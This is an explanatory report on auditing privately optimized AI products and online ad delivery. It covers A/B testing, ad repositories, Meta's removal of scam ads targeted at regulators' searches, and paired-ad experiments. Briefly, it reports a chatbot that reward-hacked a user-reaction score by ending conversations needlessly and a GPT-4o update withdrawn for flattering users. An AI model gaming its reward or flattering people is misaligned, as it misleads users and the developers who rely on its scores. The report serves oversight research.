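# Auditing hidden optimization in deployed AI systems

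## How AI products are optimized out of public view

Companies keep changing AI products such as chatbots and coding assistants after release. They rewrite the instructions the model receives, retrain the model and adjust the software around it, and they use people's responses to decide which changes to keep. An optimization loop is a repeated cycle in which a company measures how people respond to a system, changes the system to improve a chosen score, and deploys the result. Private optimization is an optimization loop whose goals, tests and results are known only to the company. An audit systematically examines evidence to determine whether an organization meets a standard or whether its claims are true. Private optimization is hard to audit from outside because users see only the latest version of a product, not the process that selected it.

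OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). A test on 1% of them would include 12 million people.

### One turn of the loop

The basic tool for optimizing AI products is the A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Companies seldom describe their tests in detail. As an exception, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft replaced the models behind Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types.

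The loop starts with the choice of a launch metric, a measurement used to decide whether a tested change goes out to everyone. The Copilot team tracked twelve measurements, including how many suggestions each user accepted or dismissed, how many accepted characters were still in the file five minutes later, and how long a suggestion took to appear. Before each test, the team named the measurements it hoped to improve. Several others were guardrails, meaning that a statistically significant worsening in any of them would count against release.

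Then the team builds the variants that the test will compare. Copilot's developers ran 208 rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each one (the reward signal), and shifts toward outputs that score higher. By the later stages, they saved a checkpoint of the model every 100 training steps and screened it on 19 test cases, then on larger benchmarks, then in their own daily work. They went on to test 24 candidates on users.

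For each test, the team randomly selected a small fraction of eligible users of VS Code, the editor in which Copilot runs, and randomly assigned half to the candidate version and half to the version then in use. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should differ, on average, only in the version they have. If their behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the version is the likely cause. Most tests lasted at least a week; the shortest lasted five days, and some lasted fourteen.

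The comparison can depend heavily on which metrics the company uses. The final Copilot model, tested alone, displayed suggestions 10.8% faster than the models it would replace. But users dismissed 12.2% more suggestions, and 30 seconds after accepting text they had kept 13.3% fewer characters. The team then changed the editor software around the same model, partly to stop ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form, and dismissals fell by 10.1% in a second test. Users received the model with the changed software.

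After a release, the loop begins again with the winning version as the new baseline. Gong and colleagues worked in two phases, and the model that won the first became part of the baseline for the second. They never tested the final system against the one they had started from, and they decline to multiply the gains of the two phases together because the tests used different users, periods and baselines. So even they don't know the project's total effect. Some companies deal with this problem by keeping a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version for a long time, to measure the lasting effect of their changes.

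### A worked example

Suppose a company gives two variants of a chatbot to 10,000 randomly chosen users each, and its launch metric is the share of users who return the next day. Of those with variant A, 50.0% return. Of those with variant B, 51.5% do. The gap is 1.5 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.500 × 0.500 / 10,000 + 0.515 × 0.485 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0071,

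or about 0.7 points. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives z ≈ 2.1. If the two variants were really equal, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 3.4% of the time. That is under the customary 5% threshold, so the company declares B the winner and releases it to everyone.

The public sees variant B, perhaps with a line in the release notes, but not variant A, so people outside the company cannot tell what it gave up by choosing B. They also don't know that the metric was next-day return. People may return because the answers were good or because the first answer left the job unfinished. The company keeps any results on accuracy, mood or spending to itself, if it measured them at all. The average also doesn't show which users changed, which matters to anyone worried about dependence on chatbots. A gain of 1.5 points could mean that everyone became slightly more likely to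 come back, or that one user in ten became 15 points more likely and the rest did not change.

An outsider also can't tell how many variants a company tried before one won. If a company tests 24 variants independently and none is truly better than the current version, the chance that at least one will look significantly better is about 46%. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their 10.1% fall in dismissals had a p-value of 0.045, which is not significant after a standard correction for testing twelve metrics, and they warn that choosing candidates by their test results can inflate the reported effects. The made-up result for variant B would not be significant after the same correction either.

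Real gains are often much smaller than 1.5 points. *SWIM* (2026) describes a seven-day test on 5% of the traffic of Kuaishou, a short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. A new ranking model increased time spent in the app by 0.351% and seven-day retention by 0.048%. *SERM* (2026) describes a 0.0359% gain in a search system's 14-day retention as a significant improvement. To detect a gap of 0.05 points as clearly as the gap in the example, a company would need 900 times as many users, or about 9 million in each group. The largest companies can routinely run tests of that size, but an outside researcher with a panel of volunteers cannot.

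### Four forms of the loop

In an A/B test of prompts or models, a company chooses between finished versions based on how users react. The versions may differ in the model or only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives a candidate model to a small number of ChatGPT users after its internal checks, then looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use.

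When developers train a model on user ratings, users' reactions shape the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports an experiment in which developers rewarded a chatbot for replies likely to earn a "Love" reaction. They trained one version with a moderate weight on this reward and another with a heavy weight, then compared each with the existing model on at least a million live prompts. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the heavy one. Anyone who looked only at Love reactions would have chosen the heavy version, even though it had the worse fault of ending conversations needlessly. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

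Online reinforcement learning shortens the delay between use and training by repeatedly updating a deployed model with rewards from live use. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has retrained a coding model on user interactions about every five hours, so outside testers have very little time to examine any one version.

Per-user personalization adapts the product to each user. Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, reports that OpenAI presents Dots, an always-on assistant unveiled in September 2026, as able to learn what matters to a user over time. Copilot's developers are adding a way for the model to take account of how often each programmer wants suggestions and how large they should be. Personalization becomes part of an optimization loop when the company measures which adaptations raise its metric and extends those. A chatbot that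 only remembers a user's name is not optimizing in this sense, but a user would have trouble telling the two kinds of personalization apart.

### Why testing a released model once is not enough

An outsider who tests a chatbot on its release day and finds nothing wrong has checked only that version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in the year after its launch, and each combined many smaller adjustments. One update did well in its A/B test but was so flattering to users that the company withdrew it within days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes checking more often what changes faster, with a deep review of a company's governance once or twice a year, a new review after each major release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring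 of the behavior that changes fastest.

Testing more often would help, but it would still cover only the versions the company selected. Suppose a company selects variants by how many users return the next day, and each winner is slightly more ingratiating than the last. Every version might pass a test of whether its behavior is acceptable, even as the small changes add up to a large one. To catch this drift early, an auditor would have to examine how the company selects variants, which requires access to the metrics, the rejected variants and the reasons for each decision.

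### Who audits, and with what access

The usual labels for auditors are confusing, though most writers agree that a "first-party" audit is one a company conducts on itself. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses "second party" for a review by someone who has a contract with the company, such as a public agency that buys its software, or by someone that contractual partner hires. It adds that some people would call a consultant paid by the audited company a "third party", although the payment may mean the review is not external. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls such a consultant a second party and keeps "third party" for organizations with no contract with the developer.

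Audits can be internal, hired or independent. A hired auditor is an outside reviewer whom the company under review chooses or pays, while an independent auditor is neither chosen nor paid by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit departments too close to the company to provide credible assurance on their own. They also doubt that paying hired auditors the same fee whatever they find is enough to protect their judgment, because the auditors may still expect future work or continued access to depend on a favorable report. Independent auditors avoid that pressure, but they have no contract with the company, which often shows them only what it shows the public.

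Access is therefore a separate question from independence. A black-box test uses only what an ordinary user or customer can do and see, which for a chatbot means sending messages and reading replies. Anything beyond that is inside access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides into several kinds. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model itself, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and retrain it. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the same internals. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as code, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's own evaluations. This last kind is the most useful for auditing private optimization, because an auditor who had all of variant B's weights might still not know that variant A had existed.

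*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, partly because an auditor can query an AI system repeatedly and see how it would behave in practice. But the auditor sees only the behavior of the version that answers the queries. During an A/B test, the auditor's account receives just one variant, and a personalized product may treat a new test account quite differently from someone who has used it for two years.

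### Advertising as a precedent

Outsiders have studied a similar problem in online advertising for years. On a platform such as Facebook, an advertiser chooses who may see an ad (ad targeting), and the platform's software then chooses which of those people see it (ad delivery). *Observing “tuned” advertising on digital platforms* (Carah, Hayden and colleagues, 2024) describes how, from 2013, platforms moved from fixed categories such as age and gender toward models that learn from users' behavior. The paper calls the result "tuned" advertising. The system continuously tests and refines the ads, the audiences and the match between them, and advertisers pay for measurable actions such as a tap or a purchase.

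AI products are hard to audit for the same reasons advertising is. Their decisions are automated and differ from person to person, and companies tune them to metrics they don't disclose. Auditors can learn from the long record of research on advertising, which includes public archives, data donated by volunteers, and experiments that exposed skewed ad delivery. The two businesses have also begun to overlap. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks.

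The comparison with advertising is weaker when it comes to evidence. A platform can show the same ad to many people and store it in an ad library, a searchable public archive where researchers can look it up later. A chatbot writes each reply afresh in a private conversation, and may answer the same question differently a minute later. Publishing an archive of those replies would expose what users had confided, and many replies would make little sense without the messages before them. Advertisers, who have more bargaining power than a person chatting with an assistant, also want to know what platforms do with their money, and Carah and colleagues count them among those pressing for more openness.

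This difference may shrink as ads become harder to archive. Platforms already assemble ads from parts that advertisers upload, and they have begun to generate the images and text as well. Carah and colleagues expect ad libraries to become obsolete as ads stop being fixed items. Their more basic objection is that a library encourages researchers to look for bad ads and bad advertisers, and draws their attention away from the system that decides who sees what. The same objection would apply to an archive of chatbot replies.

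## What ad libraries and ad explanations left out

Platforms give outsiders two main tools for studying online ads: ad libraries and ad explanations. An explanation gives one user a reason for one ad, usually through a link labeled "Why am I seeing this ad?" Facebook introduced explanations in 2014. It added its Ad Library in 2018, after Russian advertisers had posed as American activists during the 2016 US election. Google and others soon launched their own libraries. Outsiders have used these tools to catch dishonest advertisers, but have learned much less from them about how platforms choose who sees an ad.

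### What a library records

Article 39 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires "very large" platforms and search engines to keep a public repository of the ads they show. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. Each ad must stay in the repository for at least a year after it last runs. The fields below follow the list in *Full Disclosure* (2024), a test of twelve repositories by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser.

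| Field | What an outsider can look up | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The ad, the product or brand, and the subject | Which other ads a person saw around it |
| Advertiser | Who the ad is for and who paid | Whether the named payer is the real one |
| Dates | The period in which the ad ran | When, and how often, each person saw it |
| Targeting | The main groups the advertiser aimed at or excluded | Which people in those groups the platform picked, and why |
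| Reach | The number of people reached, with totals by EU country for targeted groups | Who could have seen the ad but didn't |
| Paid posts | Posts that users themselves declared as commercial | Paid posts that nobody declared |

The biggest gap is in ad delivery. Platforms run an automatic auction for each chance to show an ad, and they weight each bid by a prediction of how the user will respond. Suppose a bank and a shoe shop both target every adult in Lyon. The bank bids €10 per new customer and the shop bids €4 per sale. The platform predicts that Ana has a 1% chance of opening an account and a 1% chance of buying shoes. It predicts that Ben is just as likely to buy shoes but has only a 0.2% chance of opening an account. In a simple auction, the bank's ad is worth 10 cents when shown to Ana (1% of €10) and the shop's is worth 4 cents, so she sees the bank's ad. For Ben, the bank's ad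 is worth 2 cents and the shop's is still worth 4, so he sees the shop's ad.

A library would list two ads with identical targeting but leave out the predictions, the bids and the price of reaching each person, so a researcher could not work out why Ana and Ben saw different ads. Later experiments confirmed that if the predictions differ between, say, men and women, the audience can become skewed without either advertiser asking for it.

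Ad libraries that include spending give only coarse figures. *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* (Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy, 2020) reports that Facebook gave spending on each political ad in ranges such as $0 to $100, and views in ranges such as 1,000 to 5,000. An ad in both ranges could have cost anything from almost nothing to 10 cents per view. Even exact totals would give only an average cost per view, which hides how much more the platform charged to reach some people than others.

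Ad libraries also omit the order and pace at which ads reach each person. Carah and colleagues used a browser plug-in to collect the ads that 1,904 Australian volunteers saw in their Facebook feeds. One volunteer received alcohol ads at a steady rate, while another received them in two intense bursts, which might matter a great deal to someone trying to stop drinking. A library cannot show that difference because it does not list who saw each ad.

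### What early audits found in political ads

The early audits focused on political ads, which Facebook promised to keep for seven years. Advertisers had to declare these ads and name who paid for them. Edelson and colleagues downloaded about 3.7 million US ads from May 2018 to June 2019 and compared them with Facebook's summary reports.

Facebook's ad archive kept changing. The researchers could not retrieve 16,160 ads that Facebook's report counted, and the report no longer counted 7,817 ads that they had already downloaded. Software bugs caused some of the gaps. Others appeared because Facebook changed its rules, for instance to exempt news publishers, and applied the changes to old ads. One of the researchers reviewed 300 of the removed ads and found that 79% had probably never belonged in the archive, but a few came from candidates for office. People outside Facebook could detect missing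 ads only by keeping their own copy of the archive. After the team raised the problem, Facebook restored 46,210 ads that it had excluded by mistake.

The payer's name was also unreliable. Of the pages that ran political ads, 54.6% never named a payer, though they accounted for only 2.4% of the spending. Facebook did little to check the names advertisers did give, and a *Vice* reporter was able to run ads that falsely named US Senate candidates as the payers.

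Even so, the library helped the researchers find deceptive advertisers. They looked for near-identical ads on pages that claimed to be separate, and found 16 groups of pages posing as independent communities. Together, these groups had spent about $4 million. One group had 23 pages with names such as "Our Part Of Ohio" and "Union Patriots". Its ads cost an average of $23 each, so a reader who saw one would have had little reason to suspect a campaign.

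An archive of labeled political ads omits the political ads that nobody labeled. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) looked for these missing ads using Facebook's library, which also displayed nonpolitical ads, but only while they were running. From July 2020 to February 2021, the team collected these ads about once a day from 215,030 pages that had run at least one political ad. They checked each of the 33.8 million ads they collected again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had labeled it as political.

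Facebook labeled as political 72,678 ads that their advertisers had not declared. Three researchers read a random sample of 300 of these ads from the United States and judged that 55% were not political under Facebook's own definition. To find ads that Facebook had missed, the team looked at clearly political pages, which Facebook required to declare all their ads. These pages had run 116,963 ads that they had not declared and Facebook had not labeled. If the US error rate held worldwide, Facebook had caught only about 22% of the undeclared political ads that the study could identify.

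Facebook missed 0.85% of the ads from clearly political pages in the United States, but may have missed up to 45% of undeclared political ads in some other countries. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* counts at least 10,940 US electoral ads that Facebook never found, including some from a US senator.

Most advertisers followed the rules. The archive contained 4.2 million political ads from the period, and Facebook had to detect only 1.7% of them itself. But advertisers with something to hide have more reason than most not to declare their ads, and missed ads disappeared from the library when they stopped running. There were also likely more missed ads than the study counted, because it left out advertisers whose political ads had never been discovered.

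These results describe Facebook between 2018 and early 2021 and do not give its current error rates. The political label now matters less in the EU because Article 39 covers all kinds of ads.

### From political ads to all ads

Before the EU rules took effect, there were few public records of ordinary commercial ads. Carah and colleagues report an Australian audit of Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, X, Snapchat and TikTok, carried out with a public health group concerned about alcohol marketing. The auditors checked whether each company had a public archive, how long ads stayed in it, whether people could search and download them, and what the company disclosed about targeting, spending and reach.

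Only Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had archives of all kinds of ads. Meta removed nonpolitical ads as soon as a campaign ended, and Google removed them after 30 days. Snapchat and X offered only political ads, as downloadable files, and TikTok had no public archive. No company gave access to ads it had deleted, although these would often interest investigators most. Searches of Google's archive for Baileys, Tanqueray and Captain Morgan returned nothing, so users had to know to search for the brands' owner, Diageo.

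By the time Mozilla and its partner CheckFirst ran their tests, in December 2023 and January 2024, the DSA had led more companies to set up ad repositories, including TikTok and shops such as Zalando and AliExpress. The testers compared ads they saw on each service with its repository, repeated searches over several days, and tried the interfaces that let researchers download records automatically. They concluded that none of the repositories was fully functional.

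Some of the problems Mozilla's testers found in ad repositories were basic. X provided a slow-loading spreadsheet file instead of a searchable site. AliExpress's anti-bot software blocked the testers several times. Google still did not let people search by keyword, six years after promising better access to its ads. On Booking.com the testers struggled to match an ad on the site to its record, and at Pinterest and TikTok they found missing data and errors. Mozilla did not check whether the records were accurate, for example whether the named payer was the real one. Some services have since improved their repositories.

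### The searches that Meta cleaned up in Japan

A working search tool can still mislead people if the company knows what they will search for. In December 2025, Reuters described how Meta had used this knowledge in Japan. The investigation, which the trade publication Carrier Management republished, drew on internal Meta documents from the previous four years.

In 2024, Japanese regulators were angry about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fraudulent investment schemes and celebrity endorsements faked with AI. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Its staff noticed that the regulators were searching the Ad Library to judge how well the company was tackling scams, which one document called a "simple test".

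Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads in the library. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. The documents describe the aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

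The push worked within a few months. "We discovered less than 100 ads in the last week," staff wrote in one memo, and they had found none in the final four days. A prominent legislator told the local press that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rule that Meta had feared.

Meta then added the method to what the documents call its "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, and used it in markets including the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. For each country, staff built keyword lists "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Managers proposed removing keyword search from the library, but the company decided against it because it expected regulators to object. Instead, the company set searches to show only active ads by default, which hid scams it had already blocked, and made its systems recheck every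 ad that appeared in a new search.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about this. He said Meta had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams on the platforms. He also said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

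Both of them have a point. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and the regulators' usual searches find 1,000 of them. If staff delete 950 of those, the regulators see a 95% drop. The deletions protect some users, but the total falls by only 9.5%. Reuters did not report how many scam ads were running in Japan before and after the cleanup, so nobody outside Meta can say how much the two drops differed there.

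This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it. The regulators' test was easy to aim at because it was narrow and Meta knew what it contained. The regulators could have changed their search terms without warning. A better test would use a random sample of all the ads users had seen, drawn by someone other than Meta, but the library offers no way to take one. An audit that sent a chatbot the same well-known prompts every time would have the same weakness as the regulators' searches.

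The documents also contain the kind of estimate the regulators lacked. Meta calculated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth about $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or banned products. Taiwan then made advertiser verification compulsory, and scam ads there fell. But Meta's experiments showed that its delivery system was sending the blocked ads to users in other countries instead. A regulator who searched the library only for ads in Taiwan would have seen the decline but not that the ads were being shown elsewhere.

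### Why am I seeing this ad?

Ad explanations, unlike ad libraries, concern a particular person, but Facebook's were often incomplete and sometimes misleading when Andreou and colleagues tested them in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). The researchers bought ads, aimed them at volunteers, and compared the attributes they had chosen with the explanations the volunteers received.

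When the researchers combined several attributes, such as two interests, the explanation included at most one of them, along with basics such as age and location. Among attributes of the same kind, Facebook appeared to show the one that the most users shared.

Suppose a lender targets people interested in both football and debt relief. If 40% of users are interested in football and 1% in debt relief, the debt relief criterion narrows the audience far more. Under the rule, users would read that the lender wanted to reach people interested in football, which is true but omits the reason they would most want to know. A dishonest advertiser could hide a sensitive interest by adding a very common one.

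Meta has since redesigned its explanations. Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues traced the changes in *A Year Under the DSA* (2026), using explanations that volunteers in Germany had collected with a browser extension. Between 2017 and 2019, Facebook's explanations gave plain details such as an age range and a city, and presented all of them as the advertiser's choice. From 2023 onward, the explanations separated what the advertiser had chosen from what Meta had inferred about the user. But Meta also removed some details, such as employer and education, and stopped specifying where its data came from.

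The study covers 48,511 explanations from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. The researchers classed an explanation as precise if it gave actual values, such as "aged 18–24", and as broad if it gave only a general reason, such as "your activity". About 99% of explanations were precise on Facebook and Instagram and 77% on X, while 99% of YouTube's were broad. On X, 89% of explanations referred to the advertiser's wishes and none mentioned the platform's own algorithm. These figures measure wording, and a precise explanation can still omit the main reason, as the football example shows.

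To test the explanations' accuracy, the team set up four new YouTube profiles with different privacy settings and ran 60 searches from each, for things like car rental. Eleven ads appeared for all four profiles. The profile with personalization and search history turned on received "search terms" as a reason for these ads. According to the other profiles' explanations, the ads were based only on the time of day and the user's general location. The ads came from the same campaigns, and all four profiles had just made the same searches, so Google most likely used the search terms each time and disclosed this only to some users. The researchers could not confirm this because they had not bought the ads.

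### Repositories under the EU's rules

Benzaamia and colleagues also examined the ad repositories of Meta, Google and X. The only targeting Meta's repository lists is the age, gender and location that an advertiser chose. Google's lists five broad categories, such as "demographic info", without their values. X's lists detailed terms but doesn't label them, so a reader cannot tell whether "computer games" is a user's interest or a keyword in a nearby post.

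The researchers then bought a YouTube ad. They chose France as the location, left every other targeting option open, and let Google optimize who saw the ad. Google's repository listed location, demographic information and contextual signals as targeting chosen by the advertiser, although the researchers had chosen only the location. This was a single campaign, and the extra entries may be choices made by Google's delivery system or errors. Either way, someone who found the ad in the repository would blame the advertiser for decisions it had not made.

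For ads that the researchers could match to a record, the companies' ad repositories left out 46.5% of the targeting attributes in Google's explanations and 28.9% of those in X's. Google's figure rests on only 189 ads, and most of the missing attributes concerned the time of day, which is fairly harmless. But Google's repository also left out every "lookalike" audience, which a platform builds by finding users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. The researchers also could not find 48% of the Facebook ads and 9% of the Instagram ads they looked for in Meta's library, even though the ads had run less than a year earlier, and they don't know why.

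The law is less clear about delivery than about targeting. Article 39 requires the main parameters used to aim an ad at particular groups. Recital 95, part of the law's preamble, says repositories should include both targeting and delivery criteria. The researchers treat this as a requirement and conclude that all three companies fail to meet it. But a recital only guides how courts interpret a law and does not create a duty on its own, so the companies could dispute the researchers' conclusion.

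The Commission has so far issued one fine for breaching the repository duty, charging X €120 million on December 5, 2025, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Pingen's (2026) *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that the Commission found X's repository insufficiently transparent and access to it unreliable, nearly two years after Mozilla's testers had complained about the spreadsheet. The fine also covered the paid "blue checkmark", which the Commission considered deceptive, and poor access to data for researchers. X had 90 working days to fix the repository, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The same day, the Commission secured legally binding commitments from TikTok to make its advertising more transparent (Brandstätter and Newman, 2025, *X fined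 €120m for breach of EU's Digital Services Act*).

### Ads in chatbots

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December, there was no sign of a public repository where people could look up these ads.

That may soon change in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category that until then had contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. The designation brings ChatGPT under Article 39 (Rijo, *Explaining VLOSE*, 2026). *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) gives OpenAI until the end of December to comply, while *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), from the law firm Slaughter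 and May, gives the deadline as January 2027.

It is not yet clear which ads the repository would have to include. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, and that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use that function each month are only some of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI might argue that the rules don't cover an ad beside a reply written without a web search.

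Targeting will also be harder to record. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a system in which a language model infers what a user wants from several turns of conversation, and an auction then selects the ad. The conversation largely replaces the advertiser's list of interests as the basis for targeting. Article 39 bars personal data from repositories, so OpenAI could not publish the conversations. A repository might show that a lender had advertised in ChatGPT and how many people it had reached, but not whether its ads appeared when people wrote about losing their jobs.

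## Experiments that exposed skewed ad delivery

Researchers who could not see inside the delivery systems of Facebook and LinkedIn tested them by buying ads. They aimed the ads at balanced audiences and used the reports that every advertiser receives to check who had seen them. These black-box tests showed that Facebook sent job, housing and college ads to audiences skewed by gender or race, even though the advertiser had not asked for this.

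### How the auction skews an audience

In the earlier example of the bank and the shoe shop, the platform multiplied each bid by the predicted chance that the user would respond. Meta calls this prediction the estimated action rate. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the company's auction also takes into account the ad's quality, which its models judge partly from how often people hide the ad. The ad with the highest total value wins. The marketing agency Power Digital writes the rule as

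total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

This is a simplification, since Meta's paper does not give the scale of the quality score or say exactly how it enters the sum.

Suppose a logging company bids $2 per click on a job ad aimed at all adults. The platform predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women would click, and its quality score adds 1 cent to the ad's value. The ad's total value is 7 cents for a man ($2 × 0.03 + $0.01) and 3 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 cents, the job ad wins 70% of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women. With equal numbers of men and women online, 70% of the ad's audience is male.

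Rival advertisers can also skew an ad's audience. Suppose the platform makes the same prediction for everyone, so the job ad is always worth 5 cents, but other companies pay more to reach women. The best rival ad is worth up to 10 cents for a man and up to 20 cents for a woman. The job ad then wins half the auctions for men and a quarter of those for women, and two-thirds of its audience is male. Someone who saw only the final audience could not tell whether predictions or prices had caused the skew.

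In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues found signs of this price effect on Facebook. They ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest, probably because women cost more to reach.

### Running ads in pairs

To separate the platform's choices from the market's, Ali and colleagues developed the paired-ads method:

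1. The auditor prepares two ads that differ in a chosen respect, such as the job they offer.
2. The auditor gives both ads the same audience, budget, bidding settings and objective. The objective is the result that the platform should maximize, such as clicks.
3. Both ads run at the same time, so they face the same rivals and the same people are online.
4. The auditor collects the platform's counts of who saw each ad and compares the two audiences.

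The auditor considers only the difference between the two ads' audiences. Both audiences might be 60% female because more women were online that day, which would not be evidence of skewed delivery. But if one audience is 60% female and the other 45%, the time of day and the competition cannot explain the difference, because they were the same for both ads. The auditor can attribute it to how the platform treated each ad.

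To check whether the gap could be due to chance, auditors divide it by its standard error to get z, as in the earlier chatbot example. If each ad reaches 1,500 people, and women make up 52% of one audience and 48% of the other, z is about 2.2, above the usual threshold of 1.96. With the same audience sizes, a three-point gap would be below the threshold.

Measuring delivery by race required an extra step because Facebook told advertisers the gender and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race and address. They uploaded a list of 400,000 white voters from the areas around Raleigh and Wilmington and 400,000 Black voters from other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. When Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, the researchers could infer that the person was white.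 They also uploaded a second list with the regions reversed, so that they would not mistake a difference between Raleigh and Charlotte for a racial one. They could not infer the race of the about 10% of the ads' audience who were outside the chosen regions.

### Job and housing ads on Facebook

Ali and colleagues ran ads for 11 kinds of jobs, each with five different pictures, for 24 hours and targeted them all at the same North Carolina audience. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was more than 90% male and more than 70% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. For housing ads, the researchers estimated that white users made up 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% of the audience for cheap houses to buy.

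The researchers tested whether Facebook's users had caused these skews themselves, with men clicking on the lumber ads early on and the system then showing the ads to more men. They took pictures that they expected to interest mainly men or mainly women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the picture. Among all US adults, the invisible "male" pictures went to an audience that was about 60% male, and the invisible "female" pictures to one that was about 45% male. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had most likely classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

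In another test, the team swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours. The gender balance of the two audiences reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men or women clicked.

These results describe the researchers' own ads, and other lumber ads may reach different people. Facebook could also argue that it had shown the job ads to qualified people, or that it had only done what the advertiser asked, since the researchers had told it to maximize clicks.

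### Jobs with the same requirements

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested both defenses in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. US law lets employers favor people who meet the genuine requirements of a job, so the researchers paired jobs that had similar requirements but different workforces. One pair was delivery drivers at Domino's and Instacart. In the figures they used, 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealership and a jeweler.

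The researchers ran each pair of job ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. On Facebook, all nine trials showed a significant skew that matched the gender makeup of the existing workforces. For example, relatively more women saw the Instacart ad than the Domino's ad. On LinkedIn, only one trial showed a significant skew, and only barely.

The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test could have missed a modest skew. LinkedIn did not report gender, so the researchers adapted the voter-record method, using men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half. But LinkedIn hid the county when very few people there had seen an ad, which removed 31–43% of the data. In one trial, women accounted for 49% of the identifiable views of the Domino's ad and 54% of those of the Instacart ad. That gap is in the expected direction, but it could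 easily be chance because each ad had fewer than 500 identifiable views.

To test the second defense, Imana and colleagues repeated the Facebook trials with a different objective. In the first trials, they had asked Facebook for conversions, meaning people likely to take an action such as applying. In the repeat trials, they chose "reach", which is meant to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed but remained significant in at least two of three trials for each kind of job. The advertiser's request may therefore explain part of the skew, but not all of it.

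The paired ads do not rule out a difference in interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on an Instacart ad, and accurate predictions would then produce the same skew. The audit is good evidence that differences in qualifications did not cause the skew, but it doesn't show that Facebook's predictions were wrong.

### Ads for colleges

In 2023, after a legal settlement, Meta began adjusting its delivery of housing, job and credit ads to reduce bias. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) studied education ads, which the change did not cover. Black students made up 25% of students at for-profit colleges in the United States but 14% at public ones. Earlier research had linked for-profit colleges to higher rates of loan default and lower earnings, so it matters who sees their ads.

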